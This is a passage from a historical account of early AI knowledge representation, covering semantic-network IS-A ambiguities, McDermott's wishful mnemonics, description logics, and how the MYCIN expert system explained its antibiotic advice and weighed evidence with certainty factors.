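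Each of these has drawbacks. Kay's links make it awkward to store the denial of a statement, since denying "every" produces "some" and the links have to change throughout. Extra nodes for "every" and "some" lengthen the paths between related concepts, and short paths were much of the attraction of networks. Researchers hoped that a single structure would both store facts and imitate the way one thought leads to another. Woods called this hope an item of faith and conceded that programmers might have to keep a separate index of associations.

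He also described a structure that could not properly represent an ordinary fact. Robert Lindsay's 1963 program stored each family as a pair of parents and their children. It could find a person's uncles by looking for the parents' brothers. But it had no good way to store "Harry is John's uncle", because it had to place Harry among the siblings of either John's father or John's mother. The sentence doesn't specify which, so the program could record it only by adding a guess.

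### The meanings of "is a"

The IS-A links in the canary network look harmless, and most networks had something like them. In 1983 Ronald Brachman, in *What is-a is and isn't*, catalogued the common interpretations of such links and pointed out differences between systems that looked alike on the surface. Four uses are enough to show the problem:

- "Clara is a blue whale" places an individual in a class: BlueWhale(clara).
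- "A blue whale is a mammal" places one class inside another: ∀x (BlueWhale(x) → Mammal(x)).
- "A triangle is a polygon with three sides" is a definition: ∀x (Triangle(x) ≡ Polygon(x) ∧ ThreeSided(x)).
- "The blue whale is an endangered species" describes the kind as a whole: EndangeredSpecies(blue_whale).

A program that follows every IS-A link will correctly conclude that Clara is a mammal, but it will also wrongly conclude that Clara is an endangered species. The links have identical labels, so the program has no basis for accepting one conclusion and rejecting the other.

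Programmers also used IS-A links for generalizations that are only usually true. Most birds fly but penguins do not, so a network needs a way to cancel the flying property that penguins inherit from birds. In a later paper, Brachman objected that if programmers may cancel any inherited property, an IS-A link guarantees nothing. A programmer could record a bicycle as a kind of horse and cancel every property that does not fit, so a network of this kind can describe typical cases but cannot define anything.

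Brachman's remedy was to break IS-A into its components and build new systems from those. One component would be used to claim that something holds of every member of a class, another to define the class, and so on. The differences matter to people who ask for reasons. Suppose a lender's program contains the link "applicant with two missed payments IS-A bad risk". If that is the lender's definition, a refused applicant can only ask the lender to defend its policy. If it is a claim about all such applicants, one counterexample refutes it. If it is a claim about what usually happens, she can ask for the figures and try to show that she is an exception.

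### Programs with flattering names

The labels in a network can mislead people even when its links are unambiguous. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) wrote that AI had always been on the border of respectability, and he set out to restore some discipline from the inside. According to a summary by Ireson-Paine, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, McDermott ridiculed three mistakes that he admitted he was prone to himself. One is to act as if finding the faults in a program's first version were as good as having written the next version.

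McDermott's best-known target was what he called the "wishful mnemonic". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his complaint about researchers who give programs and data structures names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". He argued that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to show, and is likely to mislead himself most of all. McDermott said the researcher should instead call the loop G0034 and see whether he can convince anyone that it carries out some part of understanding.

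The test is easy to try. Here is a fragment that might belong to a very crude story-reading program:

```
to UNDERSTAND a STORY:
    find the SCRIPT whose KEYWORD appears in the STORY
    add every EVENT in that SCRIPT to BELIEFS
```

With neutral names in place of the suggestive ones, it becomes:

```
to G0034 a G0035:
    find the G0036 whose G0037 appears in the G0035
    add every G0038 in that G0036 to G0039
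```

In both cases, the computer looks for a matching word and copies a list. If the story is about John walking past a restaurant on the way to his dentist, the fragment will add to G0039 that he sat down, ordered and paid. Readers can easily overlook this in the original version because, when they see the word UNDERSTAND, they supply the common sense that the program lacks.

McDermott also applied the test to networks. *Truly Part of You* recounts his example of a program that represents the idea that happiness is a state of mind with an IS-A link from HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program contains only the claim that happiness is a G1073, which McDermott thought much more dubious. *Truly Part of You* goes further and replaces all the English names, so that a reader could not tell whether the program was about happiness or hamburgers.

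If applied too strictly, the test would also rule out good programs. A payroll program with scrambled names would be just as unreadable, but it would still calculate pay correctly. Programmers need meaningful names to follow the code. The test can separate the credit a program earns by its behaviour from the credit it gets for its vocabulary. SAM's answers about John's hamburger would be the same if its scripts had meaningless names, so those answers are fair evidence of what it could do, while the word "understanding" in the title of Schank and Abelson's book is not.

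McDermott's complaint still applies. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* finds wishful mnemonics throughout AI, starting with "neural" networks, which differ vastly from brains. It adds that researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to test, such as reading comprehension, although the benchmarks do not measure those skills in general. Explanations can mislead in the same way. If a lender's program prints "refused because CREDITWORTHINESS is low", the applicant will naturally take the word in its ordinary sense, but the variable may hold only the number of years she has had a telephone.

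### A survey and two replies

In 1980 Brachman and Brian Smith published the results of a long questionnaire on knowledge representation that they had sent to researchers in the field. The answers filled a special issue of the newsletter published by the AI group of the ACM, a computing society. Respondents disagreed about what a representation was, what it represented and whether logic had anything to do with it. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, read the results and found no consensus on any question of substance, or even a simple set of opposing camps.

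The questionnaire can't establish how many researchers held each view, because people chose whether to answer. Some of the disagreement may only show that respondents understood the questions differently. But if specialists couldn't agree on what the questions meant, that would also support Woods's complaint that they were using notations without having settled what the notations stood for.

Patrick Hayes had published one reply a year earlier, in *The Logic of Frames* (1979). He separated frames as a way of expressing facts from frames as a way of organising a computer's memory. As a way of expressing facts, he argued, most of the frame notation was new syntax for parts of ordinary logic. A frame becomes a predicate, and each slot becomes a relation. The host slot of the birthday-party frame, for example, becomes:

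∀x (BirthdayParty(x) → ∃y (Host(x, y) ∧ Person(y)))

In words, every birthday party has a host who is a person. The frame leaves open whether any event with a host, guests, a gift and food is therefore a birthday party. If it is, the arrow should be the ≡ of a definition. Otherwise, the frame describes birthday parties but gives no way to recognise one. This is Woods's ambiguity about the telephone in another notation, and anyone writing the formula has to choose between the two readings.

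Defaults are harder to translate into logic. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more premises are added. But the program that assumed there would be cake at Jack's party has to withdraw the assumption when it is told about the fruit. Minsky had raised this objection to logic in his 1974 memo. Hayes answered that a default depends partly on what information the program has, so it may assume cake if it has no information to the contrary. That requires a program to reason about the contents of its own memory, which goes beyond the simple translation. In 1980 several researchers, including McDermott, published formal logics in which new information can remove old conclusions.

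Hayes was right that a frame can't make a fact clearer than a formula can. But Minsky was largely concerned with how a mind finds the relevant facts quickly enough to use them, and a set of formulas doesn't help with that unless someone also decides how to store and search it. Hayes accepted that frames might be useful for this, but he objected to presenting a storage method as a new theory of what can be known.

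Newell's own reply to the survey, *The Knowledge Level* (1982), was more radical. He proposed that knowledge is something an observer ascribes to an agent to predict what it will do, rather than a data structure. The observer assumes that the agent has certain goals and will take any action it knows will lead to one of them. The agent's knowledge is whatever the observer must suppose it knows for these predictions to be correct. The symbols inside the machine belong to a lower level of description, which Newell called the symbol level.

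Two programs could store the facts in the canary network differently. One stores "has skin" once, under "animal", and finds it by following links. The other stores it separately under every species. The two have different structures, and one may be faster, but as long as they give the same answers they have the same knowledge. Newell accordingly described a representation as knowledge together with a means of access to it. On this view, renaming a program's symbols, as in McDermott's test, can't change the program's knowledge, because its behaviour stays the same. A programmer can't add to that knowledge by calling a variable BELIEFS, either.

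Newell acknowledged a weakness in his definition, which is that real agents often fail to use what they know. A program may contain all the axioms of geometry and never prove a particular theorem. An observer who assumed that it knew the theorem would predict its behaviour wrongly, and would have to examine the symbol level to find out why. The definition is also insufficient for explanation, because a statement such as "It refused her because it knew that she had missed two payments" may predict a program's decisions very well without describing how the program reached them.

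People who built expert systems were slow to grasp the distinction. Clancey had drawn on Woods in his study of MYCIN's rules, and he later warned against conflating knowledge with its representations in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993).

### Languages with fixed meanings

Other researchers kept the networks and gave them exact meanings. Brachman had begun this work in the late 1970s with a system called KL-ONE. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning with Definitional Taxonomies* (Weida, 1991) traces a family of later systems to it, all in the tradition of semantic networks and frames. The languages that came out of this work are now called description logics. Each has a formal semantics, a set of rules that determines what every expression means independently of any program that uses it.

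In such a semantics, every concept stands for a set of objects. The expression Telephone ⊓ Black stands for whatever belongs to both sets, and Telephone ⊑ Black means that the set of telephones lies entirely inside the set of black things. The readings that Woods found in a single node now have separate notations:

- Definition: BlackTelephone ≡ Telephone ⊓ Black
- General claim: Telephone ⊑ Black
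- Existence claim: Telephone(n) and Black(n), where n names some object

The meaning of IS-A changes here too. One concept subsumes another if it includes all the other's members under every choice of sets that respects the definitions. A program can prove from the definition above that Telephone subsumes BlackTelephone, even if nobody has drawn a link between them. *Living with CLASSIC* (Brachman, McGuinness and colleagues, 1991) describes a system that works this way. Its key inferences are subsumption and classification, which means finding the right place for a new concept among the existing ones. A programmer who disputes the result can check the proof, whereas a hand-drawn IS-A link rests only on its author's judgement.

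This precision had drawbacks. In 1984 Brachman and Hector Levesque showed that adding one apparently minor construction to a simple language could make subsumption, previously quick to compute, take impractically long. They therefore favoured restricted languages, in which a program could always answer correctly and on time. Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, objected that the restrictions were so severe that these supposedly general-purpose systems were no longer generally useful. A programmer who can't express a medical concept in the restricted language has to leave it out or put it somewhere that the semantics doesn't cover. Doyle and Patil preferred expressive languages that sometimes give approximate answers.

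McDermott came to doubt the larger programme of writing common sense down in logic, which Hayes had launched and McDermott himself had promoted in papers and a textbook. McDermott (1987) reported, "with special pain", mostly negative conclusions about its progress and prospects. He thought that too little of ordinary reasoning is deduction. Knowing exactly what a formula means doesn't help much if the conclusions people need don't follow from the formulas they can write.

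The repairs largely settled the narrower question of what links mean. A description logic distinguishes a definition from a general claim, and an individual's membership of a class from the inclusion of one class in another. Networks could now also keep "every" and "some" in the right order, as logicians had long known how to do. Defaults remained harder, since most description logics leave them out. Anyone who designs a database outside these languages can still introduce the old ambiguities. Woods returned to the subject in 2007 with *Meaning and Links*, which extends his points to frames with slots, tables with columns and the objects of modern programming languages.

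Formal semantics did not solve the problem of wishful mnemonics. If a programmer replaces BlackTelephone, Telephone and Black with G0001, G0002 and G0003, the program proves the same relations among them. The semantics guarantees that a conclusion follows from the definitions, whatever the symbols refer to, but not that a concept called HighRisk has anything to do with risk. Someone has to check that against the world, and a lender who relies on the program is still accountable for it.

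Not everyone in early AI made these mistakes. Woods named Shapiro and Kay as the only two people he knew of who had handled "every" and "some" adequately in their networks, and his own question-answering program, LUNAR, kept them in order by treating them as operators on whole statements. John McCarthy and Hayes had argued in 1969 for separating the question of what facts a program needs from how it should search them. Drawing knowledge as a graph was not itself a mistake, since the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had worked out a graphical notation for logic in the 1890s, with its own way of showing "every" and "some".

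## How MYCIN explained its advice to physicians

The Stanford University group that built MYCIN wanted a program to help physicians choose antibiotics for serious infections, at first infections of the blood. They started with a semantic network but gave it up. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, a chapter in the 1984 book on the project edited by Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, describes how the team struggled to turn even a page or two of a medical textbook into labelled links. The networks of the time also had no good way to draw conclusions beyond those links. The team's infectious disease specialists, Cohen and Axline, were not used to analysing their own reasoning, so asking them for everything they knew was useless. But when they discussed difficult patients and had to justify their decisions, they stated single inferences that a programmer could write down as rules. The specialists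 could then read and criticise the rules one at a time.

### One rule in two languages

The team wrote the rules in LISP, the usual programming language of AI research. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print Rule 009 in both LISP and English. Here is the LISP, with notes added on the right:

```
PREMISE: ($AND (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)    the gram stain is negative
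               (SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS))   the shape is a coccus
ACTION:  (CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY           the organism is
              NEISSERIA TALLY 800)          Neisseria, strength .8
```

A Gram stain is a dye test that divides most bacteria into two groups, and a coccus is a round bacterium. CNTXT stands for whichever organism the program is considering, such as ORGANISM-1. In MYCIN's English translation of the rule, a negative Gram stain and a round shape together give "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism is Neisseria.

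MYCIN generated that English sentence from the rule. The team built every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, such as SAME and CONCLUDE, and gave each function an English phrase with blanks in it. To translate a rule, the program filled the blanks with the English names of whatever the rule mentioned. The team therefore didn't have to write explanatory text for a new rule made from the usual parts.

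The program can also search its own rules, because CONCLUDE always lists the object, the attribute, the value, the certainty of the premise (TALLY) and the strength of the rule in that order. To find every rule that could identify Neisseria, the program goes through the rules that set IDENTITY and keeps those with NEISSERIA in the third place.

This answers part of Woods's complaint about links whose meaning nobody had settled. The procedure that runs MYCIN's rules determines what each rule does, and the program prints the same structure that it runs. The English wording could still mislead. For example, one question is whether an earlier dose of a drug was "adequate". *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges that the rules work only if the physician at the terminal and the expert who wrote the rule mean the same thing by that word.

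### Working backward from a goal

MYCIN starts from a goal, such as finding the identity of ORGANISM-1. It tries every rule that can set the identity, even after one succeeds, because most rules give only partial support. If a rule's premise depends on something unknown, finding that out becomes a new goal, and the program either looks for rules that would settle it or asks the physician. Programmers call this backward chaining because the program works from the goal back to the evidence.

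If physicians had begun by describing the patient, MYCIN would have had to understand free English. The team chose backward chaining largely to avoid this. Because the program asked the questions, it needed only answers of one or two words, according to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. A physician who knew a crucial fact had to wait for the program to ask about it. But because a rule normally prompted each question, the program could cite that rule to explain why it was asking.

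Physicians complained that MYCIN did not ask questions in the order they were used to, so the team later made it ask some standard questions, such as where and how a culture was taken, as soon as the culture came up, even if no rule needed the answers yet.

As the program works, it records its goals and rules in a history tree. This is a simplified version of the example that Scott and colleagues publish:

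```
IDENTITY of ORGANISM-1         asked (question 7)
                               Rule 009 failed, Rule 003 succeeded
    GRAM of ORGANISM-1         asked (question 11)
    CATEGORY of ORGANISM-1     Rule 037 succeeded
        HOSPITAL-ACQUIRED      asked (question 15)
```

The program took up each indented goal because a rule for the goal above it needed the answer. Rule 009 needed the gram stain. Rule 003 needed the organism's category (the broader family it belongs to), which Rule 037 could supply if the program knew whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The tree also records which condition made a rule fail. In the published figure, Rule 009 fails at its first condition, which looks like a mistake. The physician had reported a negative stain, which met that condition, so the rule should have failed at the second condition because the organism was a rod.

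### Asking WHY and HOW

A physician can respond to any of MYCIN's questions by typing WHY. In the published consultation, she does so at question 15, which asks whether the infection is hospital-acquired. Because "why" alone can mean several things, the program first prints its interpretation of her question in full. It then states the goal one level up in its tree of goals, which is to determine the category of ORGANISM-1, and says that her answer will help with this.

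Below this, MYCIN prints Rule 037 in two parts. The first part lists what it has already established about the organism, which is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). The second part gives what remains to be settled. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family that includes *E. coli*. The rule also gives weak evidence (.1) for another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

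When the physician types WHY again, the program explains the next level of its reasoning. It is determining the organism's category in order to find its identity, and it prints Rule 003. One condition of the rule is already met, because the blood culture came from a sterile source. The rule gives strongly suggestive evidence (.9) for each member of the category that has the same need for air as the organism.

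The HOW command goes down the tree instead. Each statement in an answer is numbered. The statement that the organism is facultative is 1.3, and when the physician types HOW 1.3, the program replies that Rule 027 gave evidence of .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic (living without oxygen). When she asks how it established the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question she answered.

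If the physician misread the stain, she can see from that last reply that the error came from her and find out what depends on it. She can also see, before she answers question 15, that a "yes" would make Rule 037 fail. But she can't learn from the rule why an infection caught outside hospital points to this family of bacteria. The team later traced many of MYCIN's poor answers to gaps of this kind.

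Once MYCIN has given its advice, the physician can type questions in ordinary English. The program replaces each word with a standard synonym from a dictionary of about 1,400 words and compares the result with about 50 patterns. It uses keywords to identify the relevant facts or rules, without any serious attempt to understand the question.

Some of these questions are about why MYCIN did not reach a conclusion or use a rule. If a physician asks why it ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN finds the one rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus, Rule 033, and reports that the rule requires a coccus. If she asks why it did not use Rule 112, it replies that the rule would have led it in a circle. MYCIN needed the organism's category to work out its oxygen requirement, and the oxygen requirement to work out its identity, but Rule 112 works out the category from the identity. A physician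 who suspected streptococcus could use the first answer, while the second would mainly interest whoever maintains the rules.

For some years, MYCIN explained its diagnosis better than its choice of drugs, which was the part of the advice a physician would act on. The team had written the drug selection step as ordinary LISP code, so there were no rules to print. Clancey later redesigned the step so that an algorithm proposed treatments and rules evaluated them.

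### Adding up uncertain evidence

The .8 in Rule 009 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (the conclusion is certainly false) to 1 (it is certainly true). A rule's factor is meant to express how much more strongly one should believe the conclusion after learning that the premise holds.

When a rule's conditions are uncertain, MYCIN multiplies the lowest certainty among them by the rule's factor. Suppose the physician is .9 certain that the stain is negative and .7 certain that the organism is round. Rule 009, which has a factor of .8, then supports Neisseria with a certainty of .7 × .8 = .56. If the certainty of a condition is .2 or lower, the program normally abandons the rule to avoid asking more questions for very weak evidence.

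When two rules support the same conclusion with certainties X and Y, MYCIN combines them like this:

combined certainty = X + Y × (1 − X)

If a second rule supports Neisseria with .4, the result is .56 + .4 × .44, or about .74. The second rule closes 40% of the gap between .56 and full certainty. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total never goes above 1.

Evidence against a conclusion caused more trouble. At first MYCIN added up the evidence on each side and subtracted one total from the other. Eight or nine rules in favour could bring a hypothesis to .999, and a single rule against it with a strength of .8 would then cut it to .199. This was just below the .2 threshold, so the program could drop a hypothesis that almost all the evidence supported. From about 1977 it used a different formula when X and Y had opposite signs:

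combined certainty = (X + Y) ÷ (1 − the smaller of |X| and |Y|)

With the same figures, this gives .199 ÷ .2, or just over .99.

MYCIN's explanations include these numbers, but only as running totals. In one published example, a physician asks how the program knows that an organism is *E. coli*. It lists three rules, with totals of .47, .55 and .74, and adds that she had suggested *E. coli* with a certainty of .3. If her answer came first, as the numbering of the questions implies, the three rules contributed about .24, .15 and .42. She would have to work backward through the formula to see that the third rule contributed most.

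What the numbers measure is also unclear. One rule suggests treating patients with burns for Pseudomonas. Other organisms infect burns too, but Pseudomonas often kills and resists most common antibiotics, so the experts gave it extra weight. A physician who reads "evidence" will naturally think of how likely the infection is, but part of the number reflects the danger of leaving it untreated. The printout misleads her even though it reports the rule accurately. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the book, suggests treating certainty factors as measures of importance and admits that the team's attempt to justify them by probability theory was flawed.

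Weak evidence can also add up too quickly. Ten rules with a strength of only .1 each produce a combined certainty of .65, whether or not they rest on separate evidence. In practice, though, Clancey and Cooper found that MYCIN's recommendations hardly changed over a wide range of certainty factors. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, later recommended belief networks, which rest on probability theory and avoid many of these problems.

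### From a debugging command to five reasons

MYCIN's explanations grew out of a debugging command, RULE, which Shortliffe had added to print the rule the program was working on, in LISP. At their weekly meetings, the team realised that an English version of the rule would partly justify MYCIN's question to a physician, so they built a translator. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, these translated rules were the program's only form of explanation when the first journal article on MYCIN appeared in 1973.

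In the same year, Gorry, a researcher at MIT, published an essay that greatly influenced the Stanford team. His group had written a program that gave advice on acute kidney failure using decision analysis, which compares possible actions by the probability and value of their outcomes. The program made good decisions, but Gorry doubted that decision analysis alone was enough for a program meant to help clinicians. He argued that experts could use and improve such a program only if it explained the reasons for its actions in terms a physician could understand. It also had to identify the steps and facts behind a conclusion so that the expert could correct them.

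Gorry was writing about experts who would help improve the program. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* distinguishes these experts from the people who later consult the finished system, and the Stanford team thought both groups needed explanations. Over the next two years, Randall Davis replaced RULE with WHY, introduced the history tree and added HOW. By the second journal article, in 1975, explanation had become one of the project's main topics.

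In 1984, the team wrote that explanation had not been a primary focus at first, and that they could no longer recall when the idea was first stated. It seems more deliberate in their earlier papers. In 1974 they listed seven conditions that a program must meet before physicians would accept it, and one was that it should explain enough of its reasoning for the user to decide whether to follow its advice. Scott and colleagues wrote in 1977 that the explanation system had been part of the original design. Both accounts may be true, since the 1974 list came after the debugging command but early in the program's history.

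This history partly supports the view that developers wanted explanations to find faults. Programmers could read the LISP, so the translation into English suggests a further purpose. But the specialists who supplied the rules also needed English, and they too were looking for mistakes. It is hard to say when the team stopped serving the people who built the program and began serving the physicians who would be held responsible for its advice.

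By 1984 the team had given five overlapping reasons for wanting an expert system to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Builders and users need to understand what is in the program to maintain it and use it well. Builders add rules a few at a time and need to see what each one does. Users who learn something from a program are likely to come back to it, and people who find its reasoning sensible on test cases are more likely to trust it on new ones.

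One of the team's five reasons for explanations, persuasion, is close to the argument from responsibility that Baum and colleagues later made about Herbert. The team argued that physicians are morally and legally responsible for the consequences of their actions, so they must understand why a program's recommendation is appropriate, and sometimes the program must persuade them that it is. This is the only reason the team tied to the duties of a profession, and the other four could also apply to a program such as a chess tutor.

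### What physicians said they wanted

The team had built WHY and HOW on its own intuitions before it surveyed physicians in 1980. Teach and Shortliffe described the survey in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*. It covered two groups. The first was 85 physicians who had registered for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing and filled in the questionnaire beforehand. The second was drawn from 149 physicians on the Stanford medical faculty or affiliated with it, of whom 61 (41%) replied.

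The 146 physicians rated 15 statements about what a consultation program should be able to do, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). These are some of the average ratings:

| What the program should do | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnoses and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
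| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

Explanation ranked first among the 15 capabilities that physicians rated. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate.

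The ratings do not show that physicians would give up accuracy for explanations. The statement about diagnosis demands a program that is never wrong, which physicians do not expect of their colleagues either. Someone could reject it and still care more about accuracy than about anything else on the list. A survey that tested the tradeoff would have asked physicians to choose between a program that explains itself and one that is right more often. Physicians who said in a survey that a program should explain its decisions also might not stop to type WHY when a patient was waiting.

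It is also unclear how far the results apply outside Stanford. Teach and Shortliffe warn in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to the country's physicians, because nearly everyone in their sample was an academic or had academic ties. Yet in their recommendations they see no reason to expect markedly different results from a national survey. The chapter on explanation research in the same book describes theirs as a survey of 200 physicians, but Teach and Shortliffe report 146. Adding the 29 other people who answered before the tutorial brings the total to only 175.

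When physicians rated a separate list of possible effects, they leaned slightly towards expecting patients to blame the computer for errors. The average rating was −0.23, on a scale where negative numbers meant that an effect was likely. If patients did blame the computer, physicians would have had a little less to answer for, which fits poorly with the idea that they wanted explanations because they would have to answer for the treatment.

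### Good advice that stayed out of the wards

MYCIN's advice had done well in tests before the survey. In two early studies, specialists reviewed its recommendations for 15 patients with blood infections and approved of about 75%. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that the team found this disappointing and suspected that the reviewers judged a computer more harshly than they would a human consultant. One reviewer had objected that the computer lacked an adequate sense of how sick the patient was.

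*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first published in 1979) therefore hid the source of each recommendation. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended drugs from a written summary of each case. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 without knowing that a computer had produced some of them.

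The evaluators rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN also covered the treatable organism in every case. But it received only two more acceptable ratings out of 80 than the best Stanford specialist. The statistical test showed that the ten sources of prescriptions differed, which is not surprising with a student among them, but it did not show that MYCIN was better than the specialists.

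The reviewers also often disagreed with one another. A later analysis estimated that two reviewers chosen at random would disagree about four times in ten on whether a treatment was acceptable. When the team scored the reviewers' own recommendations against one another, the average was about 70%, slightly above MYCIN's score. MYCIN therefore seems to have performed about as well as specialists on these ten cases, at least when everyone worked from paper.

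The study did not evaluate MYCIN's explanations, because the reviewers saw only its prescriptions. The team believed that doctors had rejected earlier statistical programs mainly because those programs could not explain their conclusions, but it acknowledged that proving that explanations made a difference would require a controlled study in a clinic. The team had intended to try MYCIN on the hospital wards, but never did.

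MYCIN never went into routine use. To get its advice, a physician would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in answers, many of them laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take from 30 minutes to an hour. Most physicians also seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. The team stopped developing MYCIN in late 1978, when two of its medical experts were leaving, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the researchers had become more interested in new designs. Within five years, new antibiotics had made MYCIN's knowledge badly out of date.

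None of these obstacles concerned the quality of the explanations. The team decided in advance that physicians would find the program unacceptable, so physicians on the wards never had the chance to reject it or to be persuaded by its answers to WHY and HOW. The team began work on its next program, ONCOCIN, which helped manage chemotherapy, by studying how information moved through Stanford's cancer clinic. Physicians there began using ONCOCIN on a limited scale in May 1981. A session took five to seven minutes and replaced a form they would otherwise have filled in by hand.

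## Why a record of rules did not justify the advice

MYCIN was never used on hospital wards, but William Clancey, who joined the Stanford project in January 1975, built a program called GUIDON to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules and patient cases. The job looked easy because specialists had supplied the rules, MYCIN could already print them in English, and its WHY and HOW commands could find the right one. GUIDON seemed to need only additional rules about how to teach. According to Wallis and Shortliffe's *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, it also rated each student on a four-level scale from beginner to expert.

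In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, Clancey reports his surprise at how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. GUIDON could show her which rule applied to a case, but not why the rule was right or why anyone would think of trying it at that point. An experienced physician who consults MYCIN may be able to supply both reasons herself, but a student needs to learn them because she has to handle the next patient without the program.

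The failure sent Clancey back to the rules, to find out what the specialists had left out of them.

### The tetracycline rule

One of MYCIN's rules forbids the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8. In April 1975 Clancey wrote a short essay on why this rule was so hard to understand. As Clancey recalled in 1993, he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. The missing steps are these:

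```
a young child takes tetracycline
  -> the drug settles in the growing bones (chelation)
  -> the permanent teeth turn black
  -> this is an undesirable change to the body
  -> do not prescribe tetracycline
```

MYCIN contained only the first line and the last. It could prescribe correctly without the other three because they are the same for every child, so the program never had to check them.

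A physician needs to know the reasoning behind a rule when a case is unusual. If a child has an infection that may kill her, a physician who knows the reason for the rule can decide that discoloured teeth are an acceptable harm and prescribe the drug. A physician who has only MYCIN's printout can't tell whether the rule is meant to prevent death or discoloured teeth. The reason also combines a fact about bones with a judgement about how much discoloured teeth matter, and a parent could accept the fact but dispute the judgement.

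A program has to stop the chain somewhere because, as Clancey points out, there is always a further step to explain. Asking which molecules take part in chelation, for example, soon leads into the theory of chemical bonds. He suggests that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already understand. Most of the reasons for withholding an antibiotic fit a single pattern, in which the drug causes some undesirable change such as nausea, diarrhoea or discoloured teeth. Once a student sees that tetracycline fits this pattern, she can stop, because she already understands why people don't want discoloured teeth.

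But an explanation can satisfy people and still be false. Medical students had long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spine is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research had discredited this account, but Clancey still thought it was a useful memory aid. It may well help a student prepare for an examination, but a physician who used it to decide when the rule fails would be relying on a mistake.

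### Rules that physicians could not justify

Clancey found that the specialists often did not have in mind the reasons missing from their rules. When the team asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, very often they couldn't. Some did offer reasons, but so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally went through. This is an observation from years of interviews, and Clancey gives no count of the physicians or the rules.

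If he is right, MYCIN's rules were a fair record of how the specialists worked, and the reasons were missing from both the rules and the specialists' thinking. This would support the complaint that machines are held to a double standard, because human experts would be less transparent than they seem. It would not excuse the experts from giving reasons, though. A physician who has forgotten why children should not have tetracycline can look up the reason or ask a pharmacologist, and she can be fairly sure that someone in her profession knows it. A physician using MYCIN could look up the reason for its tetracycline rule in the same way, but she would have had more trouble with a rule that combined several conditions for reasons known only to its author.

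Not every rule needs the same sort of reason. Clancey sorted the justifications of MYCIN's rules into four kinds:

| Kind | Example | What the rule rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A gram-negative rod that lives without oxygen may be *Bacteroides* (.6) | The properties of a class of organisms |
| Cause | A child under 8 should not have tetracycline | A process in the body |
| World fact | A male patient is not pregnant | Common knowledge |
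| Domain fact | A patient who swallowed a drug that the gut absorbs poorly did not receive it adequately | The medical definition of "adequately" |

For identification rules, world facts and domain facts, he thought it was enough to tell the student what kind of rule each one was. He concentrated on causal rules, which needed much more explanation.

Some of the world facts seem to need more justification than this. One is the assumption that a young man might be a military recruit, and so might live in crowded quarters where disease spreads easily. This generalisation may be wrong about a particular patient. If a lender's program refused a young man a loan because of a similar assumption, he would be unlikely to accept "common knowledge" as the reason.

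### Why one question came before another

Students also learn from the order in which an expert asks questions, because the order reveals what the expert suspects. In one meningitis consultation, MYCIN first asked, in turn, whether the patient had had neurosurgery, lived in a crowded environment, had a recent history of alcoholism, or had caught the infection in hospital. Four questions later it asked whether he had burns, which he did. A student might conclude that a good physician considers alcoholism well before burns.

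MYCIN had no such plan. When several rules could settle the same goal, the program tried them in numerical order, which reflected the order in which people had entered them. Rule 535 concerns alcoholics and Rule 543 concerns patients on steroids, so MYCIN considered alcohol first. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, an earlier version of the article, Clancey (1982) calls this order "fixed, but completely arbitrary". If a student had asked why the question about alcohol came first, the accurate answer would have been that someone had entered that rule earlier, which would have taught the student nothing about medicine.

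Some of the ordering did have a purpose, but the rules hid it. Rule 535 has five conditions:

```
IF    1) the infection is meningitis
      2) there is only circumstantial evidence
      3) the meningitis is bacterial
      4) the patient is over 17
      5) the patient is an alcoholic
THEN  the organism may be Diplococcus pneumoniae (.3) or E. coli (.2)
```

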